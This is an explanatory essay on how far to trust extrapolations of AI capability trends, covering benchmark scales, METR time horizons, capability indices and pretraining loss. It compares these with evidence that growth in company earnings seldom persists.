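# How Long AI Capability Trends Last, and How Much Weight to Give Extrapolations

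## What it means for a trend to persist, break or revert

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that it will keep changing at the same rate as before. Forecasters rely on it heavily in artificial intelligence because several important quantities have grown at a fairly steady pace for years. These include AI models' scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (training compute), and the length of task that a model can finish by itself.

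A forecaster who has several years of data on an AI capability trend, all close to a straight line, must decide how far to extend the line and which way it might bend. Modern AI has a short history and offers few finished trends to learn from. Two other fields offer many. Fast growth in company earnings seldom lasts, while technologies that have been getting cheaper often continue to do so at much the same rate. Before comparing the two, it helps to define "lasting", since people use the word for several different things.

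### Drift, volatility and breaks

A *trend* is a steady rate of change in a measured quantity over a stated period and on a stated scale. A logarithmic scale suits a quantity that multiplies, because equal ratios take up equal space and anything that doubles every year makes a straight line. Here is an invented capability score with one reading a year.

| Year | Score | Change in the natural logarithm |
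|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 182 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 406 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 817 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1,346 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3,312 | 0.90 |

The average of the five changes, 0.70, is the *drift*, or underlying growth rate. The *doubling time* is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the drift, or 0.99 years. The *volatility*, 0.16, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift. In an ordinary year, the change is therefore between 0.54 and 0.86, which means growth of 72% to 136%, a wide range for a series that looks very smooth on a chart.

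A *trend break* is a lasting change in the growth rate, upward or downward, so nobody can confirm one on the day it happens. Suppose the change in year 6 is only 0.35, half the drift. Changes about two volatilities below the drift occasionally happen by chance, so this apparent slowdown may not be a break. If the changes in years 7 and 8 are also near 0.35, chance becomes a poor explanation, and the doubling time has gone from one year to two.

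The way a trend is measured can also affect its apparent course. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found its own best-known trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The problem has since grown, according to a later METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

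### Three meanings of "revert"

When a trend speeds up, somebody usually predicts that it will revert. They may mean that the level will fall back to the old line, that the growth rate will return to its earlier value, or that the growth rate will move to the average of similar cases, whatever the series did before. These three claims lead to very different forecasts, and only the two about the growth rate are *reversion* in the strict sense.

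METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In its original dataset, METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. If the best model has a horizon of one hour and progress then runs twice as fast for two years, with a doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon will double 24 / 3.5 = 6.86 times and reach 116 hours. At the old pace, it would double 3.43 times and reach 10.8 hours. The table shows the horizon after two further years.

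| After the two-year speed-up | Doubling time in years 3 and 4 | Horizon at the end of year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The fast pace continues | 3.5 months | about 13,400 hours |
| The growth rate returns to its earlier value | 7 months | about 1,250 hours |
| The growth rate moves to the average of similar cases (assumed here to be slower) | 14 months | about 380 hours |
| The level falls back to the old line | no growth at all | 116 hours |

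In the bottom row, the level rejoins the old line, which would require progress to stop completely for two years while the line caught up. Hardly anyone who predicts a slowdown means this, but a forecaster who ignores the recent points and extends the old line from where it was implicitly predicts such a stop.

If the old growth rate returns, the horizon stays 10.8 times as high as it would have been without the speed-up, and the series stays two years ahead of schedule. The lead equals the length of the speed-up multiplied by (old doubling time / fast doubling time − 1), so a shorter burst produces a shorter lead. A comment under the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* applied this reasoning to an actual burst, which it attributed to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). The commenter reckoned that if the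 acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year, "a one-time effect". Because that gain would be permanent, forecasts of when AI will cross some threshold should move earlier by the full lead, even if the old pace is expected to return.

Should a forecaster ever expect the level to fall back? Statisticians have two simple models of a noisy trend, and they give opposite answers. Write $y_t$ for the logarithm of the quantity in year $t$ and $\mu$ for the drift. In the first model,

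$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t,$$

there is a fixed line, and each year's shock $e_t$ moves the quantity off it for that year only. In the other, a random walk with drift,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

each year starts from wherever the last one ended. A shock $n_t$ therefore stays in the level for ever, and there is no line to go back to. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared the two on records of technology costs and found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. For technology, at least, this counts against expecting the level to fall back. The growth rate is another matter. In the simplest random walk the shocks are independent of one another, so after an unusually fast year the best guess for the next year is just the drift again.

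Reversion to the average of similar cases is harder to anticipate, because the trend's own past data may not show that average. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) argues that abnormally rapid economic growth has rarely persisted, although economic forecasts invariably extrapolate recent growth. It warned that China and India might grow much less rapidly than people then expected. If a country has grown fast throughout its modern record, evidence of the slower rate it might revert to has to come from other countries.

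### Ceilings, and breaks upward

A trend can also level off, meaning that its growth rate falls to zero as the quantity approaches a ceiling. This differs from reversion, where the growth rate settles at some ordinary value and the quantity keeps growing. In the classic example, an epidemic, the number of people ever infected grows exponentially at first, then flattens as fewer people are left to infect, producing an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid).

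In the standard S-curve, the growth rate equals the early growth rate multiplied by the unused share of the ceiling. If the invented score has a ceiling of 100,000 and an early growth rate of 0.70 a year, then at a score of 3,312 about 97% of the ceiling is unused and the score is growing at 0.68 a year. With a volatility of 0.16, nobody could distinguish that rate from 0.70. Less than five years later, the score would reach half the ceiling and its growth rate would have fallen to 0.35. A straight line so far is therefore very weak evidence that no ceiling lies ahead.

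The fact that exponential growth must eventually flatten is weak evidence that it will flatten soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential must flatten, and collects forecasts that put the flattening too early. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates kept predicting that the decline would slow, but it continued. Forecasts of solar power deployment also repeatedly expected growth to level out too soon. The essay also describes how the airspeed record did hit a ceiling, but only after several generations of engine had each reached their limits and been replaced by a better one. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when there was no longer the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. A forecaster who had correctly worked out the limits of the propeller would still have badly underestimated how fast aircraft would fly. To predict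 when growth will end, it helps to know about the process behind the curve, such as how many people a disease has left to infect.

Trends can also break upward, as some in AI recently have, and a real break can appear on some measures but not others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on some metrics from around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But on an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight trend fitted best. That benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

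OpenAI's figures for *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, show a sharper bend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

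A faster stretch of improvement may reflect a new growth rate or a jump in level. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for something close to a jump. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, together with computing power it had not yet used. The arithmetic only partly supports this. gw puts about five or six months between the first model of the fast stretch and GPT-6.2 Astra. Six months on the new slope lower the loss by 0.078, whereas two years on the old slope lower it by 0.044. Saved-up research at the old pace therefore covers a bit more than half of the drop. Unused computing power would have to supply the rest, unless the old slope understates the pace of research because so little of it was reaching the models. If gw is right, the loss will stay at its lower level,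 but the rate of improvement will drop once the backlog runs out.

### Luck, selection and the reference class

Growth can also appear to slow when the underlying trend has not changed. If a hundred series all have a true drift of 0.50 and a volatility of 0.16, their growth rates measured over five years will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.16 / √5, or about 0.07. The steepest series will typically show a rate of about 0.68, which is roughly a doubling every year. A forecaster who picks that series because it is striking and extends its measured rate will overestimate its growth over the next five years, which should be about 0.50, or a doubling every 17 months.

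This is *regression to the mean*. The idea goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of parents with those of their adult children. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives a business example. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will, on average, do somewhat worse this year, because exceptional results usually include some good luck that does not carry over. Charts of AI progress are selected in a similar way, since people publish and share the steep, smooth ones. A forecaster who chooses among a dozen benchmarks after seeing the results has probably picked a trend that is partly luck.

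A forecaster can't tell from one series alone how much of a striking growth rate is luck, and has to look at other cases. A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a *base rate*, meaning how often an outcome occurred in that set or what its average was. If 50 earlier series doubled yearly for five years and 20 of them kept doubling yearly for another five, the base rate of persistence is 40%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that neglecting such information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. They also saw that it is hard to choose the class. For a new book, it could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general, and a class broad enough to give solid statistics may be too mixed to be very informative about that book.

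Kahneman and Tversky correct a forecast by moving it toward the average, and they move it further when the forecaster has less predictive skill. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when the average for its category is 4,000, and believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a rough estimate of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The editor should keep that fraction of the distance from the average, which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The forecast would be 4,000 with no predictive skill and 12,000 with perfect skill.

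One objection that matters for AI is that a forecaster who always moves towards the average will almost never predict a truly exceptional case. Kahneman and Tversky granted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. That is a good reply for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts. It is weaker when there is only one case and a miss would have very serious consequences, although even then the best estimate can stay the same as long as the decision allows for the extreme outcome.

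The weak point in the editor's calculation is the 80%, which is a guess about the editor's own skill. Records of past forecasts would be better. Where none exist, a forecaster can make some by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then, and scoring the forecast against what happened. In the invented series, a forecaster at the end of year 4 would have seen an average change of 0.65 and forecast a score of 2,579 for year 5. The actual score was 3,312, so the forecast was 22% too low.

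One such score means little. Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise from every feasible starting year for 53 technologies, each time using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors include those caused by any trend breaks in the records, even though the model doesn't include breaks. Selection can bias these results too, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, which a forecaster partway through those records could not have known.

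## Choosing which measure of AI capability to extrapolate

AI capability has no natural unit, so a forecaster must choose a measurable proxy. The usual choices are the score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, and pretraining loss. The choice can determine the forecast, because progress across the same models may seem to be slowing down on one measure and speeding up on another.

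### A single benchmark score

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. No score can pass 100%, so the curve has to flatten as models approach that limit, however fast they are improving. Forecasters can allow for this by converting the score $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which have no upper limit. This invented series improves by exactly one unit of log-odds a year.

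| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | | −2 |
| 1 | 27% | 15 | −1 |
| 2 | 50% | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 73% | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 88% | 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 95% | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 98% | 3 | 4 |

Progress is steady when measured in log-odds, but in percentage points it speeds up and then slows down. A forecaster in year 3 who extended the latest gain in percentage points would predict 96% for year 4 and an impossible 119% for year 5.

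Log-odds aren't the true scale either. They treat the step from 50% to 73% as equal to the step from 95% to 98%, which depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies across the questions. If the forecaster converts the same scores with the normal (bell) curve instead, the yearly gains after year 2 are 0.62, 0.56, 0.49 and 0.43, a slowdown of almost a third.

Flaws in the test matter most when scores are near the top. Suppose 2% of the questions have wrong answer keys. A model that scores 97% has solved 97 of every 98 questions it could get right, so its log-odds are 4.6 rather than the 3.5 calculated from the raw score. In the invented series, that gap is more than a year of progress. Guessing also distorts scores near the bottom, since a model that knows nothing will score about 25% on four-option questions. Epoch AI corrected for both in its WeirdML V2 index by rescaling each score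 to the range between pure guessing and the best attainable score.

### An index over many benchmarks

Single benchmarks also wear out. Most saturate within years or even months, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, meaning that the best models all score so high that the test can no longer separate them. Their solution, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts models and benchmarks on one scale with a two-parameter logistic model:

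$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%.

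The equation lets a forecaster compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on it and 27% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B's capability is two units above A's and C's is one unit above B's, so C's is three units above A's. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

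The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.65. ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Saying that ECI rose by 10% is therefore meaningless. Differences between scores carry information, but their relative sizes depend on the assumed S-curve. *Messier* (2026) built a separate capability scale from other data and checked it against ECI by comparing how the two rank the models. Agreement in rankings supports the order of the models, but it can't show that the gaps between them are the right size.

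A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The index also uses each model's best result on a benchmark across all test settings, according to *Frontier Lag*. A rise in the index may therefore partly reflect longer thinking time.

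### Time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because benchmark percentages say little about real work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve to the probability $p$ of success on a task of length $t$, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

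$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, and time in minutes, this horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The same agent's 80% horizon is 26 minutes, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can run by itself. Its performance can also vary widely among tasks that take people a similar amount of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

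The human times are less certain than they appear from the smooth chart. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. With a doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any forecast milestone by about five months. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for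 this.

### Pretraining loss

Language models begin their training by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 60% gives a loss of 0.51. Forecasters use the average loss over text that the model has not seen. Even an ideal model would not reach zero, because some text is unpredictable.

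Loss is attractive to extrapolate because it changes smoothly and needs no tasks or pass marks. But its value depends on the test text and on how the developer divides that text into tokens, so figures from different companies are rarely comparable. It also leaves out much of what now makes models useful, and a forecaster who tracked only loss could have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, was a good proxy for the capability of early language models, according to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), but later stages of training and the use of reasoning have made it unfit as a general measure.

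### One history, three shapes

Ho and colleagues also found a way to convert their index into time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

The next table starts at GPT-4's capability and adds 0.55 units a year, roughly the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the best models. The last column applies their logistic model to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 3.

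| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 16% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 84% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 96% |

All three columns describe the same models, but capability rises in a straight line, the horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year, and the benchmark score levels off. Someone who calls progress steady and someone who calls it explosive may therefore agree on the facts, and we can't tell which of them is right from the shape of the curve.

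As long as the conversion holds, a straight line in the index and exponential growth in hours are the same claim. But suppose that above some task length, each extra unit on the index multiplies the horizon by a smaller factor, and the 3.69 in the formula drops to 2. With the index still rising by 0.55 a year, the horizon would triple each year, and its doubling time would go from about four months to nearly eight. A forecaster tracking the index would report that the trend continued, while one tracking the horizon would report that it broke. Forecasters therefore have to state which scale they are using in advance, because otherwise they could count almost any outcome as a success.

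There is already evidence that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, although the relation is close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the horizon by ten. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but a doubling time measured while models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes may be a poor guide to how fast longer horizons will grow.

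Converting to hours also magnifies uncertainty. An error of 0.1 in the index changes the horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units for the yearly gain. After three years, projections from the two ends of that interval differ by 0.66 units, which is an elevenfold difference in hours. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

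### When the tasks run out

Saturation affects time horizons as well as percentage scores. If an AI succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is at or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

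Uncertainty about the most recent models matters most, because they have the most influence on whether a trend seems to be bending. Capability indices have the same weakness. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates its own index, reports that measurement error varies widely across models. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

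A benchmark can also look like a good measure to extrapolate by chance. When Ho and colleagues checked how well individual benchmarks predicted METR's horizons, 20 of the 38 had too few models in common to test. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, explained 97% of the variation, but on only about ten models. The median for the 18 testable benchmarks was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than simply guessing their average. A forecaster who chose FrontierMath because of its 97% would probably find a weaker fit on new models, through regression to the mean. The benchmarks still in use are also a selected group, because researchers tend to keep tests that separate current models and retire the rest.

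### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

In November 2026, METR replaced its outdated set of tasks. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about one working week on the longer tasks, and that the exponential trend had continued.

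Models did less well on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Ratings on evaluation design did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

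Those ratings show the direction of progress but not its rate, because nobody knows how many steps separate the two labels or what comes after them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI has probably improved fastest on the same kind of work that produces the measures easiest to extrapolate. Epoch AI raised the same caution about its finding of faster progress, which came mostly from programming and mathematics.

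### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared AI progress on tidy tasks with progress on real work. He took data on employees' real tasks from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from a Google document on Gemini 4. He then compared the 80% horizons inside the companies with those implied by benchmarks and those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. To get the benchmark horizons, he converted ECI scores into METR horizons. The table shows how many times longer the projected horizons were than the internal ones.

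| Source of the projected horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimated ECI frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam argues that benchmark tasks tend to be better defined and less messy than real work. He adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October.

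The 80% threshold makes the internal figures look especially low. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If that figure and the 12 minutes describe the same kind of work, a METR-style curve through both puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at about two hours, still far short of a working week. Performance also varied widely by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A single horizon averages over these differences. It also depends on what counts as success. The Rundown AI noted that in an earlier set of OpenAI results, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and that the charts left out uncertain outcomes.

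Naam records three objections to his comparison, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, because he converts an index into hours at a level where METR's old tasks could no longer measure hours reliably. Another is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. Such a lead could inflate the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the frontier of the whole field, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare matching models.

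The third objection is that employees sometimes assign work that nobody could complete as specified. If 15% of tasks are like that, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This alone would cut the invented agent's measured horizon from 26 minutes to about 5, a factor of five, which leaves most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no AI can have an 80% horizon.

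Some of the remaining difference may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and it says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need. An employee who knows the code might finish in one hour a task that takes a contractor five. If the internal data use employees' times, the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable.

For extrapolation, the size of the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons matters less than whether it is growing. If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter but double just as fast, they are five doublings behind, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. METR found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels for other kinds of task. If real-work horizons grow more slowly, the delay lengthens every year and benchmark forecasts become steadily worse. Naam's evidence suggests that the gap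 may be widening, but it covers only four months, which is too short a period to establish this.

### What to check before extending a series

- Count the tasks that the best model still fails. If few remain, leave out the newest points or give them their full error bars, then see whether the trend survives.
- Redraw the series on a second reasonable scale. If an apparent speed-up or slowdown disappears, the scale produced it. State the forecast in the units that will decide whether it was right.
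- Find out whether the tasks, tools or time limits changed along the way. If they did, compare models tested under both versions. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals.
- Choose the measure, the start date and the models before looking at how well a line fits, and run the same forecast on the measures that lost out.
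- Look for data on the real outcome at two or more dates. One date shows how far the benchmark is from real work, and it takes at least two to compare their growth rates.

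## What company earnings show about extrapolating growth

Company accounts allow a large test of extrapolation, because thousands of firms publish results every year and investors have good reason to predict them. In an early study of British firms in the 1950s, *Higgledy Piggledy Growth* (1962), the economist Ian Little found that past earnings growth was almost no guide to later growth. Rayner and Little examined the question again in *Higgledy piggledy growth again* (1966), using British earnings and dividends from 1951 to 1961.

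Those samples were small. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covered firms on the three main US stock exchanges from 1951 to 1998, an average of about 2,900 a year. It tracked sales, operating income (before depreciation, interest and tax) and the earnings left for shareholders after nearly all costs.

They measured everything per share. If a company doubles its earnings by doubling its share count to buy a rival of equal size, its earnings per share haven't grown and its shareholders are no better off. They also treated dividends as reinvested in the same stock. Otherwise a firm that pays out its profits would seem to grow more slowly than an equally good firm that keeps them.

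### The runs test

A firm's growth over several years may owe everything to one freak year. Chan and colleagues therefore counted runs. They found the median growth rate among all firms in each year, then counted the firms that beat it every year for a given number of years. If one year's growth reveals nothing about the next, a firm has a 50% chance of beating the median each time, and its chance of doing so five times in a row is

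$$0.5^5 = 0.031, \text{ or } 3.1\%.$$

On average, 1,884 firms had earnings data and survived for the next five years. Chance alone would produce 59 winning runs among them, and the actual number was 57.

| Firms that beat the median every year | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.0% | 16.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income | 50.0% | 13.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
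| Earnings | 50.0% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Chance alone | 50.0% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Sales growth clearly persists, with twice as many five-year runs as chance would produce. Growth in operating income shows slight persistence, and earnings growth shows none.

Beating the median every year is a strict standard. Even Microsoft missed a ten-year run of above-median earnings growth, because it fell just short in 1994. But allowing for one bad year hardly changes the result. In Chan and colleagues' data, 9.9% of firms beat the median for earnings growth in exactly five years out of six, compared with the 9.4% expected by chance.

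### Firms already on a winning run

Even firms with a proven record of earnings growth were no more likely than chance to repeat it. Chan and colleagues selected firms whose growth had beaten the median in each of the past three years. For earnings, an average of 222 such firms survived the next three years, and 28 of them beat the median in all three. That is 12.5%, the rate expected by chance. For sales, 22.8% repeated their run, almost twice the chance rate.

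A record of fast sales growth improves a firm's odds of continuing it, but doesn't make it dependable. Firms whose sales growth had beaten the median three years in a row beat it again the next year 59% of the time. For earnings growth, the figure was 48%. Among firms with five straight years of above-median earnings growth, 5.1% managed another five, slightly more than the 3.1% expected by chance. But only 43 firms a year had such a record, so the difference is about one firm a year.

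Technology and drug companies seemed more likely to sustain their growth, because patents and specialised knowledge might protect it. Of 331 surviving firms in these industries, 14 (4.1%) had above-median earnings growth five years in a row, where chance would give 10. The comparison somewhat favours these firms, since the median included slow-growing firms such as electricity and water companies. The technology group beat that median in 50.9% of single years. At that rate, chance would give 3.4% of firms a five-year run, so the group's faster average growth explains a little of the excess.

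### Competition, and why sales outlast profits

Chan and colleagues attribute the result to competition. High profits attract rivals, who copy the product or cut prices until profits return to normal. When a line of business is unprofitable, some firms leave and the rest can recover.

Sales face less of this pressure. Changes in what customers want tend to last for years, and a firm can keep adding stores, products and markets. It can also increase sales by cutting prices or offering easy credit, but this reduces its profit margin. Suppose a firm's sales grow by 20% a year for three years, from 100 to 173, while its margin falls from 10% to 5.8%. Its profit is about 10 at both the start and the end. Chan and colleagues point to the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose sales grew rapidly while their losses mounted.

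Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that profitability moves about 38% of the way back to its mean each year. According to a summary by LeCompte, their sample averaged 2,304 firms a year from 1964 to 1995, and they measured profitability as return on assets. If the normal return is 10% and a firm earns 20%, its expected return is 16.2% a year later and 13.8% the year after that. At this rate, the gap halves in about 17 months, and less than a tenth of it remains after five years. A single rate is a simplification, because Fama and French also found that profitability reverts faster when it is below the mean or far from it in either direction.

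For a firm whose assets stay at 100, that first step cuts profit from 20 to 16.2, a fall of 19%. The firm would need 23% more assets to keep its profit at 20. The *level* of profitability is falling back in this case. The evidence on technology costs gives little reason to expect that kind of reversion. Rivals respond to how profitable a business is now, so an exceptional year makes a decline more likely, whatever the earlier growth rate was.

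Competition is a plausible explanation for Chan and colleagues' finding that profit growth fails to persist, but the runs test doesn't establish it, because errors and one-off events in the accounts could produce the same pattern. The competition explanation gets some support from evidence on research and development (R&D), which can give a firm something that rivals find hard to copy. In Chan and colleagues' data, a firm that spent 10% of its sales on R&D grew its earnings about 2.5 percentage points a year faster over five years than a firm that spent nothing on it. *R&D and Performance Persistence*, a study of British companies from 1990 to 2003, also linked R&D to consistent growth in sales and gross income, but only in industries where firms need to do R&D.

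### Noise, losses and missing firms

One-off events can hide a steady trend. Suppose a firm's ordinary business earns 100, then 110, then 121, growing by 10% a year. If it writes off 50 on a failed factory in the second year, it reports 100, 60 and 121, so its reported growth is −40% followed by +102%. The write-off ends any run of high growth, although the underlying trend did not change. As in the fixed-line model described earlier, one shock produces two misleading growth rates.

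The runs test is also poor at detecting small lasting advantages. In Chan and colleagues' data, half of all firms had one-year earnings growth between −7% and +36%. With that spread, a firm whose true growth rate was always five percentage points above the typical firm's would beat the median in only about 57% of years. It would do so five years in a row about 6% of the time, so a forecaster looking for winning runs could easily miss it.

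Another problem is that 29% of firms had negative earnings in an average year, and no sensible growth rate can be calculated from a loss. Growth rates are also of little use when earnings start near zero. A firm that goes from one cent a share to fifty cents has grown by 4,900%. For the runs test, Chan and colleagues ranked every firm by its change in earnings relative to its share price. They then gave each loss-making firm the growth rate found at the same rank among profitable firms. The test uses only whether a firm is above or below the median, so extreme growth rates have little effect on the result.

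Firms that disappear are harder to account for, because only firms that survive five years can have a five-year run, and survivors are likely to be healthier. Chan and colleagues compared firms that lasted at least ten years with firms that lasted five but were gone by the tenth. The long-lived firms had five-year earnings runs 3.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the others. The gap was wider among technology firms, at 5.2% and 3.2%. Survivorship therefore makes growth look more persistent than it is, which strengthens the negative finding for earnings and weakens the case for treating technology firms as an exception.

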